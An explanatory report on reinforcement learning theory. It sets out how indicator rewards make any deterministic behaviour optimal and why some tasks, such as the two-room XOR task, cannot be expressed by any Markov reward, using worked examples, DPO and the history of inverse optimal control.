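# "Every behaviour maximizes some reward" and the limits of Markov reward: two results that are often confused

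## Reward, policies and what it means to maximize

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent receives a number, called the reward, at each step and learns to act so as to maximize the total over time. The reward function is the rule that determines this number. Because such a rule can assign a number to almost anything (cans collected, games won, seconds wasted), researchers commonly treat it as a general way to specify a goal.

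Two claims about what reward functions can express seem to contradict each other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) includes a proof that any behaviour is optimal for some reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward function, which is roughly one that depends only on the current step and not on what came before. If a task is a way of behaving, and every way of behaving is optimal for some reward, then it seems that every task should have a reward. Yet both claims are true. Whether they conflict depends on what one means by a behaviour, a task, a reward and an optimum, and informal discussions of reward tend to use all four terms loosely.

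### The reward hypothesis

According to the reward hypothesis, maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives, called the reward, is a good way to understand "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". The computer scientist Richard Sutton put the hypothesis forward in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It now appears in the field's main textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. In the book's examples, a robot learning to walk gets reward in proportion to its forward motion, a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step before it escapes, and a chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Sutton and Barto warn that the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it, because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them and still lose the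 game.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) pairs the hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy is right about intelligence and Sutton is right about goals, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. Taha describes a 2023 session in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas agreed that the hypothesis also has a fundamental role in understanding moral cognition and decision-making.

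Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, reject the hypothesis, arguing that several natural kinds of task, including those with more than one objective and those that call for caution about risk, fit no scalar, Markovian reward function. The Markovian restriction matters because Sutton's sentence does not include it. That sentence also leaves open what form a goal takes, such as one best way of acting or a ranking of many. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward to the syntax of a language and place its meaning in preferences over behaviour, so on their view a reward of 7 means nothing by itself.

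### An environment with two rooms

In this report, an environment is a decision problem without a reward. It has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a start state s₀, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which sets how much less later rewards count. Adding a reward function gives a Markov decision process, the standard model of the field. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto point out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that this is best seen as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

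Most of what follows needs only a very small environment. There are two rooms, left and right, and the agent starts in the left one. In each room it can take action 1 or action 2, and both actions always lead to the other room. The agent therefore alternates between the rooms forever and controls only which action it takes on each visit. Abel and colleagues use this environment in their proofs, and Bowling and colleagues return to it. To keep the arithmetic easy, let γ = 1/2.

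### Policies

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form it may use everything that has happened so far, so it assigns a probability to each action given the whole history:

π(a | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ)

This is a history-dependent policy. In the two-room example, one such policy always takes action 2 in the right room and alternates between actions 1 and 2 on successive visits to the left room, starting with action 1. No one could follow this policy knowing only which room they are in.

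A stationary policy looks only at the current state, so it has the simpler form π(a | s). It may still be stochastic, meaning that it leaves the choice partly to chance. For example, "toss a fair coin in each room" is a stationary policy. A deterministic stationary policy is a function from states to actions, π: S → A. With two rooms and two actions there are 2² = 4 of these, labelled 11, 12, 21 and 22. The first digit gives the action in the left room and the second gives the action in the right room, so policy 12 takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right.

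"Markov" describes separate properties when applied to policies and to rewards, and only the second is relevant to the 2021 theorem. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) follows common usage in calling a policy Markovian if it chooses actions based on the current state and the time step. Such a policy could take action 1 in the left room for the first ten steps and action 2 from then on, which a stationary policy cannot do.

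### Rewards that look back and rewards that do not

A Markov reward function assigns a number to a single step:

R: S × A × S → ℝ

The three arguments of R(s, a, s′) are the current state, the action and the next state. Abel and colleagues also count a reward as Markov if it uses fewer of these, such as the state and action, or the state alone. A reward of 3 for taking action 2 in the right room is Markov. So is a reward of 1 for every step spent in the right room, which depends only on the state. Where the next state is uncertain, one can replace R(s, a, s′) with its average over next states, R(s, a), without changing any policy's value.

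A history-dependent reward may use the whole sequence up to now. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives the type as

R: (S × A)⁺ × S → ℝ

where (S × A)⁺ stands for any non-empty string of state–action pairs. The example there is an agent in a simulated office that has several errands to run in a fixed order, and gets 1, 2 and 10 for completing them in that order. Whether arriving at a desk earns anything depends on where the agent has already been. In the two rooms, "5, once, on taking action 2 for the third time" is a reward of this sort.

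Bowling and colleagues give a general recipe for making such rewards. Suppose somebody can put a number u(h) on every finite history h, according to how good it is. Then let the reward for a new step t after history h be the improvement that the step brings:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel when we add up the rewards, so the total is u of the complete history minus u of the empty one. The agent that collects the most reward therefore also produces the best history. But Bowling and colleagues note that computing this reward in general requires a complete record of the past, which an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to do. Abel and colleagues give a related reason for studying Markov rewards: the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that rewards defined on histories may be a poor target for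 learning.

### Return and value

The return is what one trajectory, one particular run of states and actions, is worth. It is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A constant reward of 1 gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ = 1/2. The value of a policy is its expected return from the start state:

V(π) = E[G], when the agent starts in s₀ and follows π

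Take a Markov reward for the two rooms that pays 6 for action 1 and 3 for action 2 in the left room, and 0 for action 1 and 3 for action 2 in the right room. An agent following 12 then receives 6, 3, 6, 3 and so on. The sixes arrive at steps 0, 2, 4, …, and contribute 6 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 6 × 4/3 = 8. The threes arrive one step later each time and contribute 3 × (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …) = 3 × 2/3 = 2. The value of 12 is therefore 10. The same sum for the other policies gives:

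| Policy | Rewards received | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6, 0, 6, 0, … | 8 |
| 12 | 6, 3, 6, 3, … | 10 |
| 21 | 3, 0, 3, 0, … | 4 |
| 22 | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 6 |

For these four policies, return and value are equal because no chance is involved. With the coin-tossing policy, they can differ. The return from a single run can be anything from 4 to 10, depending on how the coin falls, while the value is the average return, 7.

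The factors 4/3 and 2/3 have a meaning of their own. They measure how much time the agent spends in each room, with later visits counting for less. In general, let μ(s, a) be the discounted sum, over all steps, of the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a. Then, as Grand-Clément shows,

V(π) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a), summed over all states and actions

For policy 12, μ is 4/3 for action 1 on the left, 2/3 for action 2 on the right and 0 for everything else, so V = 4/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 3 = 10 again. The formula separates μ, which depends only on the policy and the environment, from the reward R, and it is linear in R. Most proofs about what rewards can and cannot do start from this formula.

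### Optimal and uniquely optimal

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value, including policies that choose actions at random or use memory of the past. In a finite environment with a Markov reward, some optimal policy is always stationary and deterministic, so memory gives no advantage. Grand-Clément calls this result the fundamental theorem of Markov decision processes.

Let V*(s) be the best value that any stationary policy can get from state s. In the example, V* is 10 for the left room and 8 for the right. After any history that ends in s, the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected V* of the next state is at most V*(s) under any policy, because the history changes neither the reward on offer nor the odds of where the agent goes. Repeating the argument for n steps shows that a policy could beat V*(s) only through what happens after step n. Discounting shrinks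 that contribution towards zero as n grows, so no policy can beat V*(s). In the example, the policy that alternates its action in the left room has a value of 9.2, against 10 for policy 12. The proof requires a reward that ignores the past, since a history-dependent reward would let the history change the reward on offer.

More than one policy can be optimal. A policy is uniquely optimal only if every policy that behaves differently has a strictly lower value. Under the reward in the table, 12 is uniquely optimal, since any departure from it, on any visit, lowers the reward on that step by 3 and gains nothing later. If action 2 in the left room also gave a reward of 6, policy 12 would still be optimal with value 10, but so would 22 and every other policy that takes action 2 on the right, whatever it does on the left. Two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches do not count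 as behaving differently, because they produce the same trajectories and so have the same value under any reward. This cannot happen in the two-room example, because the agent visits both rooms whatever it does.

The similar-sounding term *uniformly optimal* has a different meaning. In Grand-Clément's terminology, it describes a policy that is optimal from every possible starting point. Sutton and Barto include this stronger condition in their definition of "optimal", and they too allow a problem to have several optimal policies. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change which policies are optimal. For example, adding 1 to each entry of the sample reward raises all four values by 2.

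Much of the confusion about the two claims begins with ties between policies. Suppose every action in both rooms gives a reward of 1. All four policies then have value 2, as does every stochastic or history-dependent policy, so all of them are optimal and none is uniquely optimal. If the first claim meant only that every behaviour is optimal for some reward, this constant reward would prove it in every environment, and the claim would be worth very little. People usually have in mind a version that uses an indicator reward, which rewards the agent only for doing what a given policy does.

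## In what sense every behaviour maximizes some reward

The claim that every behaviour maximizes some reward can mean several things. The weakest version is true of all policies, but only because it lets other policies tie for the maximum. If the policy must earn more reward than every other policy, the claim holds for some kinds of policy and fails for others, and the reward may have to depend on the past. Each version has a proof of a few lines.

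### Constant rewards

As the previous section showed, every policy is optimal under a constant reward. Ties like this are a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring from an agent's behaviour which reward it is maximizing. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, characterizes the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always contains the reward that is 0 everywhere, a difficulty that Ng and Russell point out, according to the blog summary *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

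In the two-room example the set is easy to write down. Both actions lead to the same place, so an agent loses nothing later by taking whichever action pays more now. Policy 12 is therefore optimal exactly when

R(left, 1) ≥ R(left, 2) and R(right, 2) ≥ R(right, 1)

It is uniquely optimal exactly when both inequalities are strict. A constant reward satisfies them only with equality.

According to Mindermann and Armstrong's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Ng and Russell tried to rule out the empty solutions by looking for the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the others by the most. If we apply that rule to policy 12, with rewards between 0 and 1 that may depend on the action, the widest possible gap in each room is 1. The only reward with that gap in both rooms is the indicator reward for policy 12, which gives 1 for action 1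 on the left, 1 for action 2 on the right, and 0 for everything else.

### The indicator reward

For any deterministic stationary policy π, the indicator reward is

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

The reward at each step is at most 1, so no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ). Policy π gets 1 at every step and reaches that maximum. Any policy that behaves differently has, at some step t, a probability p > 0 of taking an action that π would not have taken. Its value is then at least γᵗp below the maximum, because it can't make up the loss by getting more than 1 at other steps. So π is uniquely optimal, leaving aside what a policy would do in states that π never reaches.

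With γ = 1/2, the indicator reward for policy 12 gives these values:

| Policy | Rewards received | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 4/3 |
| 12 | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 2 |
| 21 | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| 22 | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 2/3 |

The indicator reward is Markov. It's easy to miss this, because informal versions of the argument often speak of whole histories, which gives the impression that the trick works only by letting the reward look back. For deterministic stationary policies it doesn't need to. (It does need to look at the action. In the two rooms, a reward that depends on the state alone gives every policy the same value.)

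An indicator reward merely describes a policy, but it can look like an ordinary reward. The sample reward in the previous section gave 6 and 3 for the two actions on the left, and 0 and 3 for the two on the right. That is three times the indicator reward for policy 12, plus 3 for every visit to the left room. The agent visits the left room equally often whatever it does, so the extra 3 adds 4 to the value of every policy and leaves their order unchanged. More generally, one can add v(s) − γE[v(s′)] to the reward, where v(s) is any number chosen for each state and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the next state. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel except for v(s₀), which is the same for every policy.

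Mindermann and Armstrong use the same indicator reward in a proof about people whose degree of rationality we don't know. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner that turns the reward into a policy. Their proof pairs the indicator reward with a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Greedy planning often does badly with ordinary rewards because it ignores the future, but it is optimal here because the best action in every state also has the highest immediate reward.

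Researchers also use the idea in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) first considers a deterministic expert with a discrete set of actions, and a reward of 1 for taking the expert's action and 0 for any other. An agent trained on this reward could imitate the expert exactly. In practice nobody has the expert's whole policy, so the method estimates which state–action pairs the expert would produce and rewards the agent for staying among them. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses a simpler scheme, which gives a reward of 1 for state–action pairs in the expert's recorded trajectories and 0 for all others. It proves a bound on how far the learner's behaviour can differ from a deterministic expert's when the data are finite.

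### Policies with memory

The proof for the indicator reward assumed that π depends only on the current state. The earlier policy that always takes action 2 in the right room and alternates between actions 1 and 2 on successive visits to the left room violates this assumption, and no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal. As the previous section showed, for any Markov reward in a finite environment some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, which here means 11, 12, 21 or 22. All four behave differently from the alternating policy, and at least one of them does as well or better.

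A Markov reward can still make the alternating policy optimal if ties are allowed. For example, the reward could be 1 for both actions on the left and for action 2 on the right. But then every policy that takes action 2 on the right is optimal, including 12 and 22, so the reward doesn't distinguish the alternating policy from the others.

To single out the alternating policy, the reward has to depend on the history. Rohin Shah gives the general recipe in a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*:

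U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy earns 1 at every step, and any other policy earns less. Shah calls U a utility function, but since it gives a number at each step, it works as a history-dependent reward. With γ = 1/2, the alternating policy has a value of 2. Policy 12 matches it except on every second visit to the left room, at steps 2, 6, 10 and so on. These misses reduce its value by 1/4 + 1/64 + 1/1024 + … = 4/15, to about 1.73.

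One can also keep the reward Markov and change the environment by splitting each room into two copies, so that the agent passes through left-A, right-A, left-B and right-B before it returns to left-A. The alternating policy now takes action 1 in left-A, action 2 in left-B and action 2 in both copies of the right room. It is therefore stationary, and the ordinary indicator reward makes it uniquely optimal. This example needs only one extra bit of memory, but for an arbitrary policy the state may have to contain the entire history, as Mindermann and Armstrong note when they extend their framework to non-Markovian behaviour. No state then occurs twice, so even the two-room environment has infinitely many states.

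This shift is easy to make without noticing. Someone who says that a Markov reward exists for any behaviour "if the state is rich enough" has changed the environment, and therefore which rewards count as Markov.

### Episodes that end

So far we have assumed that the agent acts forever. Many tasks end, as when a game finishes or a robot reaches the exit, and in those tasks the 1/0 version of the indicator reward can fail.

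Suppose an agent starts in a lobby. It can leave, which ends the episode, or it can step into a corridor and walk up and down for as long as it likes. Policy π leaves at once. Since a policy must specify an action for every state, π also has an action for the corridor, which is to keep walking. Let γ = 0.9. Under the indicator reward for π, leaving pays 1 and then nothing more. Stepping into the corridor pays 0, because π wouldn't do it, but from then on the agent gets 1 for every step of walking:

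0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9

An agent rewarded for behaving like one that leaves at once therefore collects the most reward by never leaving. It gives up one point to live longer and collect more.

The failure depends on the discount factor. An agent that follows π gets at least 1 from its next action, while one that departs from π gets 0 now and at most γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) later. If γ is below 1/2, this is less than 1, so departing is always worse. At exactly 1/2, following π and departing from it tie in the lobby. Above 1/2, where practical work usually sets γ, the agent in the lobby does better by staying there. A greedy planner of the kind in Mindermann and Armstrong also avoids the failure, because it gives future rewards no weight.

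The repair is to subtract 1 from every reward:

R(s, a) = 0 if a = π(s), and −1 otherwise

The agent's total reward can now never exceed 0, and π receives exactly 0. Any departure from π lowers the total, and later steps can't make up the loss because their rewards are at most 0. In the lobby, leaving is worth 0 and stepping into the corridor is worth −1. The proof now holds regardless of when the episode ends, with or without discounting. In an endless environment, subtracting 1 from each reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. When episodes can end, the total amount subtracted depends on how long they last, which removes the incentive to prolong them.

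Shah's claim that any other policy gets less reward needs the same qualification, because it holds when histories never end but can fail when they do. Besides using the 0/−1 reward, one can fix this by giving a reward of 1 for each action that follows π until the first deviation, and 0 from then on. An agent that has deviated then gains nothing by surviving. This reward depends on whether the agent has ever deviated, so unlike the 0/−1 reward, it is not Markov.

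### Policies that use chance

No reward of either kind, Markov or history-dependent, can make a truly stochastic policy uniquely optimal, so long as the agent maximizes expected return.

To see why, imagine that an agent with a stochastic policy tosses all its coins before it starts and writes down the results. It then follows a deterministic policy, which may need memory because the coin for its third visit to a room may have landed differently from the coin for its first. The value of the stochastic policy is the average of the values of the deterministic policies the coins could have selected. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so at least one of those deterministic policies does at least as well as the stochastic one.

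Under the sample reward from the previous section, tossing a fair coin in each room has a value of 7, which is the average for the four deterministic policies and 3 less than the value of policy 12. Coin-tossing can be optimal only if every deterministic policy that the coins might select is also optimal. In the two rooms, this requires both actions to earn the same reward on the left, and likewise on the right. Any Markov reward that makes coin-tossing optimal therefore makes every policy optimal.

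Two natural ways of adapting the indicator reward fail for a stochastic policy. Suppose a policy takes action 1 in the left room with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1. If we give a reward of 1 for any action the policy might take, both actions get 1 and the reward doesn't reflect their proportions. *Random Expert Distillation* notes this problem for stochastic experts, whose possible actions may cover every state–action pair. If we instead reward each action with its probability, an agent that follows the policy expects 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 per visit, while one that always takes action 1 gets 0.9. The reward then favours always taking the expert's most likely action over matching the expert's behaviour. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* likewise reports that its reduction fails when the expert is stochastic.

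A history-dependent reward could reward the agent for taking action 1 on close to nine of every ten visits. But an agent that takes action 1 nine times and then action 2 once, in a fixed cycle, would receive as much reward as one that chooses at random. Expected return depends on the sequence of events, and a deterministic agent can produce any one of the possible sequences.

A computer usually gets its random numbers from a deterministic procedure started from a seed. If the state includes the seed and the step number, a policy that uses these numbers is deterministic, and the indicator reward applies to it. Mindermann and Armstrong mention such pseudo-random policies as another case their framework covers. An observer who can't see the seed will still find the behaviour random, and so can't write the reward down.

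### A penalty for departing from a reference policy

Stochastic policies can be uniquely optimal if the agent maximizes something other than expected return. A common choice is to add a penalty for departing from a reference policy π_ref. Let ρ be the policy that the agent follows and let β > 0 set the strength of the penalty. The agent then maximizes

J(ρ) = E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − β log(ρ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)))]

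The penalty is high when the agent takes actions that are much more likely under its policy than under the reference policy. The penalty depends on the agent's action probabilities as well as on what happens, so J isn't an expected return in the sense of the previous section, and the averaging argument doesn't apply to it.

Now pick any stochastic policy π and set the reward to

r(s, a) = β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

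For the moment, suppose that π and π_ref both give every action some probability. When we put this reward into J, the reference policy cancels, and each step contributes β log(π(a | s) / ρ(a | s)). The average of this over the agent's own choice of action is −β times

KL(ρ ‖ π) = Σ ρ(a | s) log(ρ(a | s) / π(a | s)), summed over all actions

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two are identical. So J(ρ) is at most 0, and the agent reaches 0 only by following π in every state it visits, which makes π uniquely optimal. Since no step can contribute more than 0 on average, the result also holds for episodes that end.

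The policy with the 0.9 and 0.1 split makes a good test. Let the reference policy be a fair coin and let β = 1. The reward is log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.588 for action 1 and log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.609 for action 2. For a single visit to the left room:

| What the agent does | Expected reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes action 1 | 0.588 | 0.693 | −0.105 |
| Takes action 1 with probability 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 |
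| Tosses a fair coin | −0.511 | 0 | −0.511 |

Always taking action 1 still collects the most reward, but the penalty more than cancels the advantage. With the penalty and finite rewards, the optimal policy gives some probability to every action that the reference policy might take. To make the agent avoid one of these actions completely, the reward for that action would have to be minus infinity. No finite reward can therefore single out a deterministic policy, whereas without the penalty, deterministic policies are the only ones that a reward can single out.

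This formula is the basis of direct preference optimization, a method for training language models that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The state is a prompt x, the action is a whole response y, and the reference policy is the model before this stage of training. The older procedure collects people's judgments about which of two responses is better, fits a reward function to these judgments and then trains the model to maximize that reward minus the penalty. For any reward r, the solution to the second step is

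π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is hard to compute because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. Under the usual statistical model of human comparisons, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so Z(x) cancels. We can therefore write the probability of each human judgment directly in terms of π and adjust the language model to make those judgments likely, without fitting a separate reward function. The 2023 paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

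In that setting the formula has empirical content, because the comparisons come from people rather than from the policy, and a model can fit them well or badly. If we instead compute r from a finished policy, the formula always fits perfectly, as the indicator reward does.

### Where the idea comes from

Control engineers met this problem decades before modern reinforcement learning. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, asked what a person steering a machine is trying to optimize. They proposed to start with the control the operator applies and look for the performance measure it optimizes. Engineers usually did the reverse, looking for the best control under a given measure. Obermayer and Muckler recognized that every control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some loss function, and concluded that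 the problem needs restrictions for its answers to be meaningful. They took their restrictions largely from a 1964 paper by Rudolf Kalman, which covered only linear systems with linear control laws and quadratic performance measures.

Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved that every linear system with nondynamic feedback, meaning control that responds only to the current state, is optimal for some quadratic measure, provided that the measure may include a term that multiplies the state by the control. For a system that applies the control u = Kx in state x, one such measure is a loss equal to the squared difference between u and Kx. Expanding the square gives the term that multiplies x by u. The loss is 0 when u = Kx and positive otherwise, so it is the 0/−1 reward in another form.

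The construction reappeared in writing about AI. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) assigns utility 1 to a history if every action in it is the one that a given agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise. Any agent can then count as a utility maximizer, and Dewey concluded that utility maximizers as a class have no characteristic behaviour. By 2012, participants in LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, were mockingly calling this kind of function the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Critics complained that giving a 1 to whatever a system does and a 0 to everything else makes no predictions. One defence was that even a trivial utility function refutes the claim that human behaviour fits none. Both sides were right, because the critics were discussing whether the function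 is useful for prediction and the defence was about whether one exists.

Shah gave the history-based version in 2018 to argue that maximizing some utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed. Shah credits Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) with an earlier use of the construction, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They let H be the set of histories in which an AI system behaves as its user intends. They argue that if H isn't empty, rewarding the agent only while its history belongs to H ensures that every optimal policy stays within H. They use the existence of such a reward function to justify trying to learn one from human feedback, but their argument doesn't help anyone find H, which is most of the difficulty.

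### What the indicator reward leaves out

Writing down the indicator reward for a policy π requires already knowing what π does in every state. An agent that chose its actions by maximizing this reward would have to work out which action π takes, assign that action a reward of 1 and the others 0, and then take the action with the highest reward, which is the one it identified in the first step.

The indicator reward also doesn't predict what the agent will do in a situation where we haven't seen it act. Suppose we have watched an agent take action 1 in the left room but have never seen it in the right room. Two indicator rewards fit the observation, one for policy 11 and one for policy 12, and the construction gives no reason to prefer either. Or suppose that a new action 3 lets the agent stay where it is. A reward of 1 for every step spent in the right room predicts that the agent will go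 there and stay. The indicator reward for policy 12 has no entry for action 3. We could fill in a 0, but that would be a guess about the agent, not something we learned from the reward. This is a serious loss, because Mindermann and Armstrong give transfer to new environments as one of the main reasons to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude indicator rewards if we must infer the planner as well as the reward. They measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that together generate a policy contain enough information to reconstruct it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The indicator reward and the greedy planner take only a few more lines of code than the policy, so they are close to the minimum complexity.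 A realistic account of a person's wants and biases is likely to be longer. Reversing the signs gives another pair that is almost as short, with a reward of −1 for what the person does and a planner that always chooses the action with the lowest reward. This pair also reproduces the person's behaviour exactly.

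## What Markov reward cannot express

A Markov reward can single out any deterministic stationary policy, apart from what the policy would do in states it never reaches. But someone who sets a task may want to accept several policies, or treat some failures as worse than others. Abel and colleagues proved that Markov rewards can't express some tasks of these kinds.

### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob, who tries to collect as much reward as possible. Alice first chooses a task and then looks for a reward function that conveys it to Bob. Keeping these steps separate matters because if the reward function defined the task, every task would have a reward function by definition.

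Alice could define the task by naming the best policy, but this leaves out a lot. Take a grid of cells with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" picks out the best way to act, but it doesn't rank the failures. Walking into the fire and standing still forever both miss the goal, and Alice presumably thinks the fire is worse. Abel and colleagues therefore let Alice define a task in any of three ways:

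| Task | What Alice supplies | When a reward expresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | A non-empty list of good policies | All policies on the list have the same value, and all others have a lower value |
| Policy ordering | A ranking of policies, possibly partial | The policies' values agree with every comparison in the ranking |
| Trajectory ordering | A ranking, possibly partial, of state–action sequences of a fixed length | The sequences' returns agree with every comparison in the ranking |

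A set of acceptable policies is a policy ordering with only two ranks. A trajectory ordering can capture instructions such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least a subgoal within twenty".

The paper makes six assumptions:

- Rewards are Markov and deterministic.
- Alice compares only deterministic policies (by definition, these are also stationary).
- The environment is finite.
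- The discount factor belongs to the environment, so Alice can't choose it.
- Only the behaviour that a reward favours matters, not how easily Bob could learn from it.
- Value or return from the start state decides whether a reward expresses a task.

The second assumption makes the negative result stronger. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and a reward that can't rank even these correctly can't correctly rank a larger class that includes them.

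### One action in each room

The main negative result, Theorem 4.1, is that for each of the three kinds of task, there is some environment and some task of that kind that no Markov reward function can express in that environment. Because this is an existence claim, one example of each kind is enough to prove it, and the two-room environment provides all three.

Suppose Alice wants Bob to take each action in exactly one room and doesn't mind which action goes where. The acceptable policies are 12 and 21. Abel and colleagues compare this task to XOR, the logical operation "one or the other but not both".

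With γ = 1/2, the value of the policy that takes action i on the left and action j on the right is

V(ij) = 4/3 × R(left, i) + 2/3 × R(right, j)

Policies 12 and 21 together use each of the four rewards once, and so do 11 and 22. The weights are also the same, so for any Markov reward

V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22)

Under the sample reward from the first section, for example, 10 + 4 = 8 + 6. Suppose a Markov reward makes 12 and 21 both optimal, with value V*. The left side is then 2V*. Neither 11 nor 22 can have a value above V*, so both values must equal V* for the right side to match. Any Markov reward that makes 12 and 21 optimal therefore makes all four policies optimal, so no Markov reward expresses the task. A different discount factor would change the weights 4/3 and 2/3 but not the argument.

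This also proves the result for policy orderings, since the task is itself a policy ordering. For trajectory orderings, let each sequence last two steps, one in each room. The return is then R(left, i) + γR(right, j), and the same sums are equal.

The identity also restricts how Alice can rank the policies. There are 24 ways to rank four policies without ties, but Markov rewards can produce only 8 of them. If 11 is the best policy, then action 1 must give more reward than action 2 in each room, which makes 22 the worst. The other two can come in either order. Alice can put any policy first, but her choice determines which one comes last.

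### Why optimal policies can be mixed

The XOR task fails for a reason that applies to every finite environment. With V*(s) again standing for the best value obtainable from state s, an action a is optimal in s exactly when

R(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] = V*(s)

When the reward is Markov, this condition doesn't depend on what the agent does in other states or has done in the past. If two optimal policies both reach every state, then every action that either of them takes is optimal. A policy that copies one of them in some states and the other in the rest is therefore optimal too. In the XOR task, the best action in the right room depends on the action taken in the left room, which the condition rules out.

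Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, turn this into an exact test for the strict version of a set of acceptable policies. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that keep to a fixed list of permitted actions in each state, with at least one action per list. States that a policy never reaches again need separate treatment. One suitable reward gives 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other, which generalizes the 0/−1 indicator reward to several permitted actions per state.

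In the two rooms, Alice can permit action 1, action 2 or both in each room. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 expressible sets, out of the 15 non-empty sets of the four policies. The other six are {12, 21}, {11, 22} and the four sets that leave out just one policy.

Another example from Abel and colleagues is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. Suppose the grid has nine cells and the agent starts in a random one. If a Markov reward makes all four policies optimal, then all four moves are optimal in every cell. All 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies are then optimal, including those that change direction from one cell to the next.

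The random start matters. If the agent always starts in the same cell and its moves never fail, its position shows which way it has been going, so a Markov reward can penalize any change of direction. Markov reward then fails to express the task just because some unacceptable policies differ from an acceptable one only in cells that neither visits.

Unreached states can even make a set with one acceptable policy inexpressible. In an example from Abel and colleagues, an agent stays in the left room as long as it takes action 2 there. Alice accepts policy 21 but not 22, which differ only in the right room. Since neither policy ever enters that room, no reward can give them different values. This is a weaker objection to Markov reward than the XOR task, because the two policies Alice wants to distinguish produce the same behaviour.

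### Accepting policies that are nearly optimal

The strict criterion for a set of acceptable policies requires all the good policies to have equal value. Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker *range* criterion, which lets the good policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every bad one.

Some sets of policies meet the range criterion for a suitable reward but can't meet the strict one (their Proposition 3.1). The example is {11, 12, 21}, which excludes only the policy that always takes action 2. If the three good policies tie, 22 must tie with them, because V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22). But a reward of 1 for action 1 in either room gives 11, 12, 21 and 22 the values 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, which meets the range criterion.

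No Markov reward can express the XOR task, even under this criterion. If 12 and 21 both had higher values than 11 and 22, the values of 12 and 21 would have the larger sum, but the two sums must be equal.

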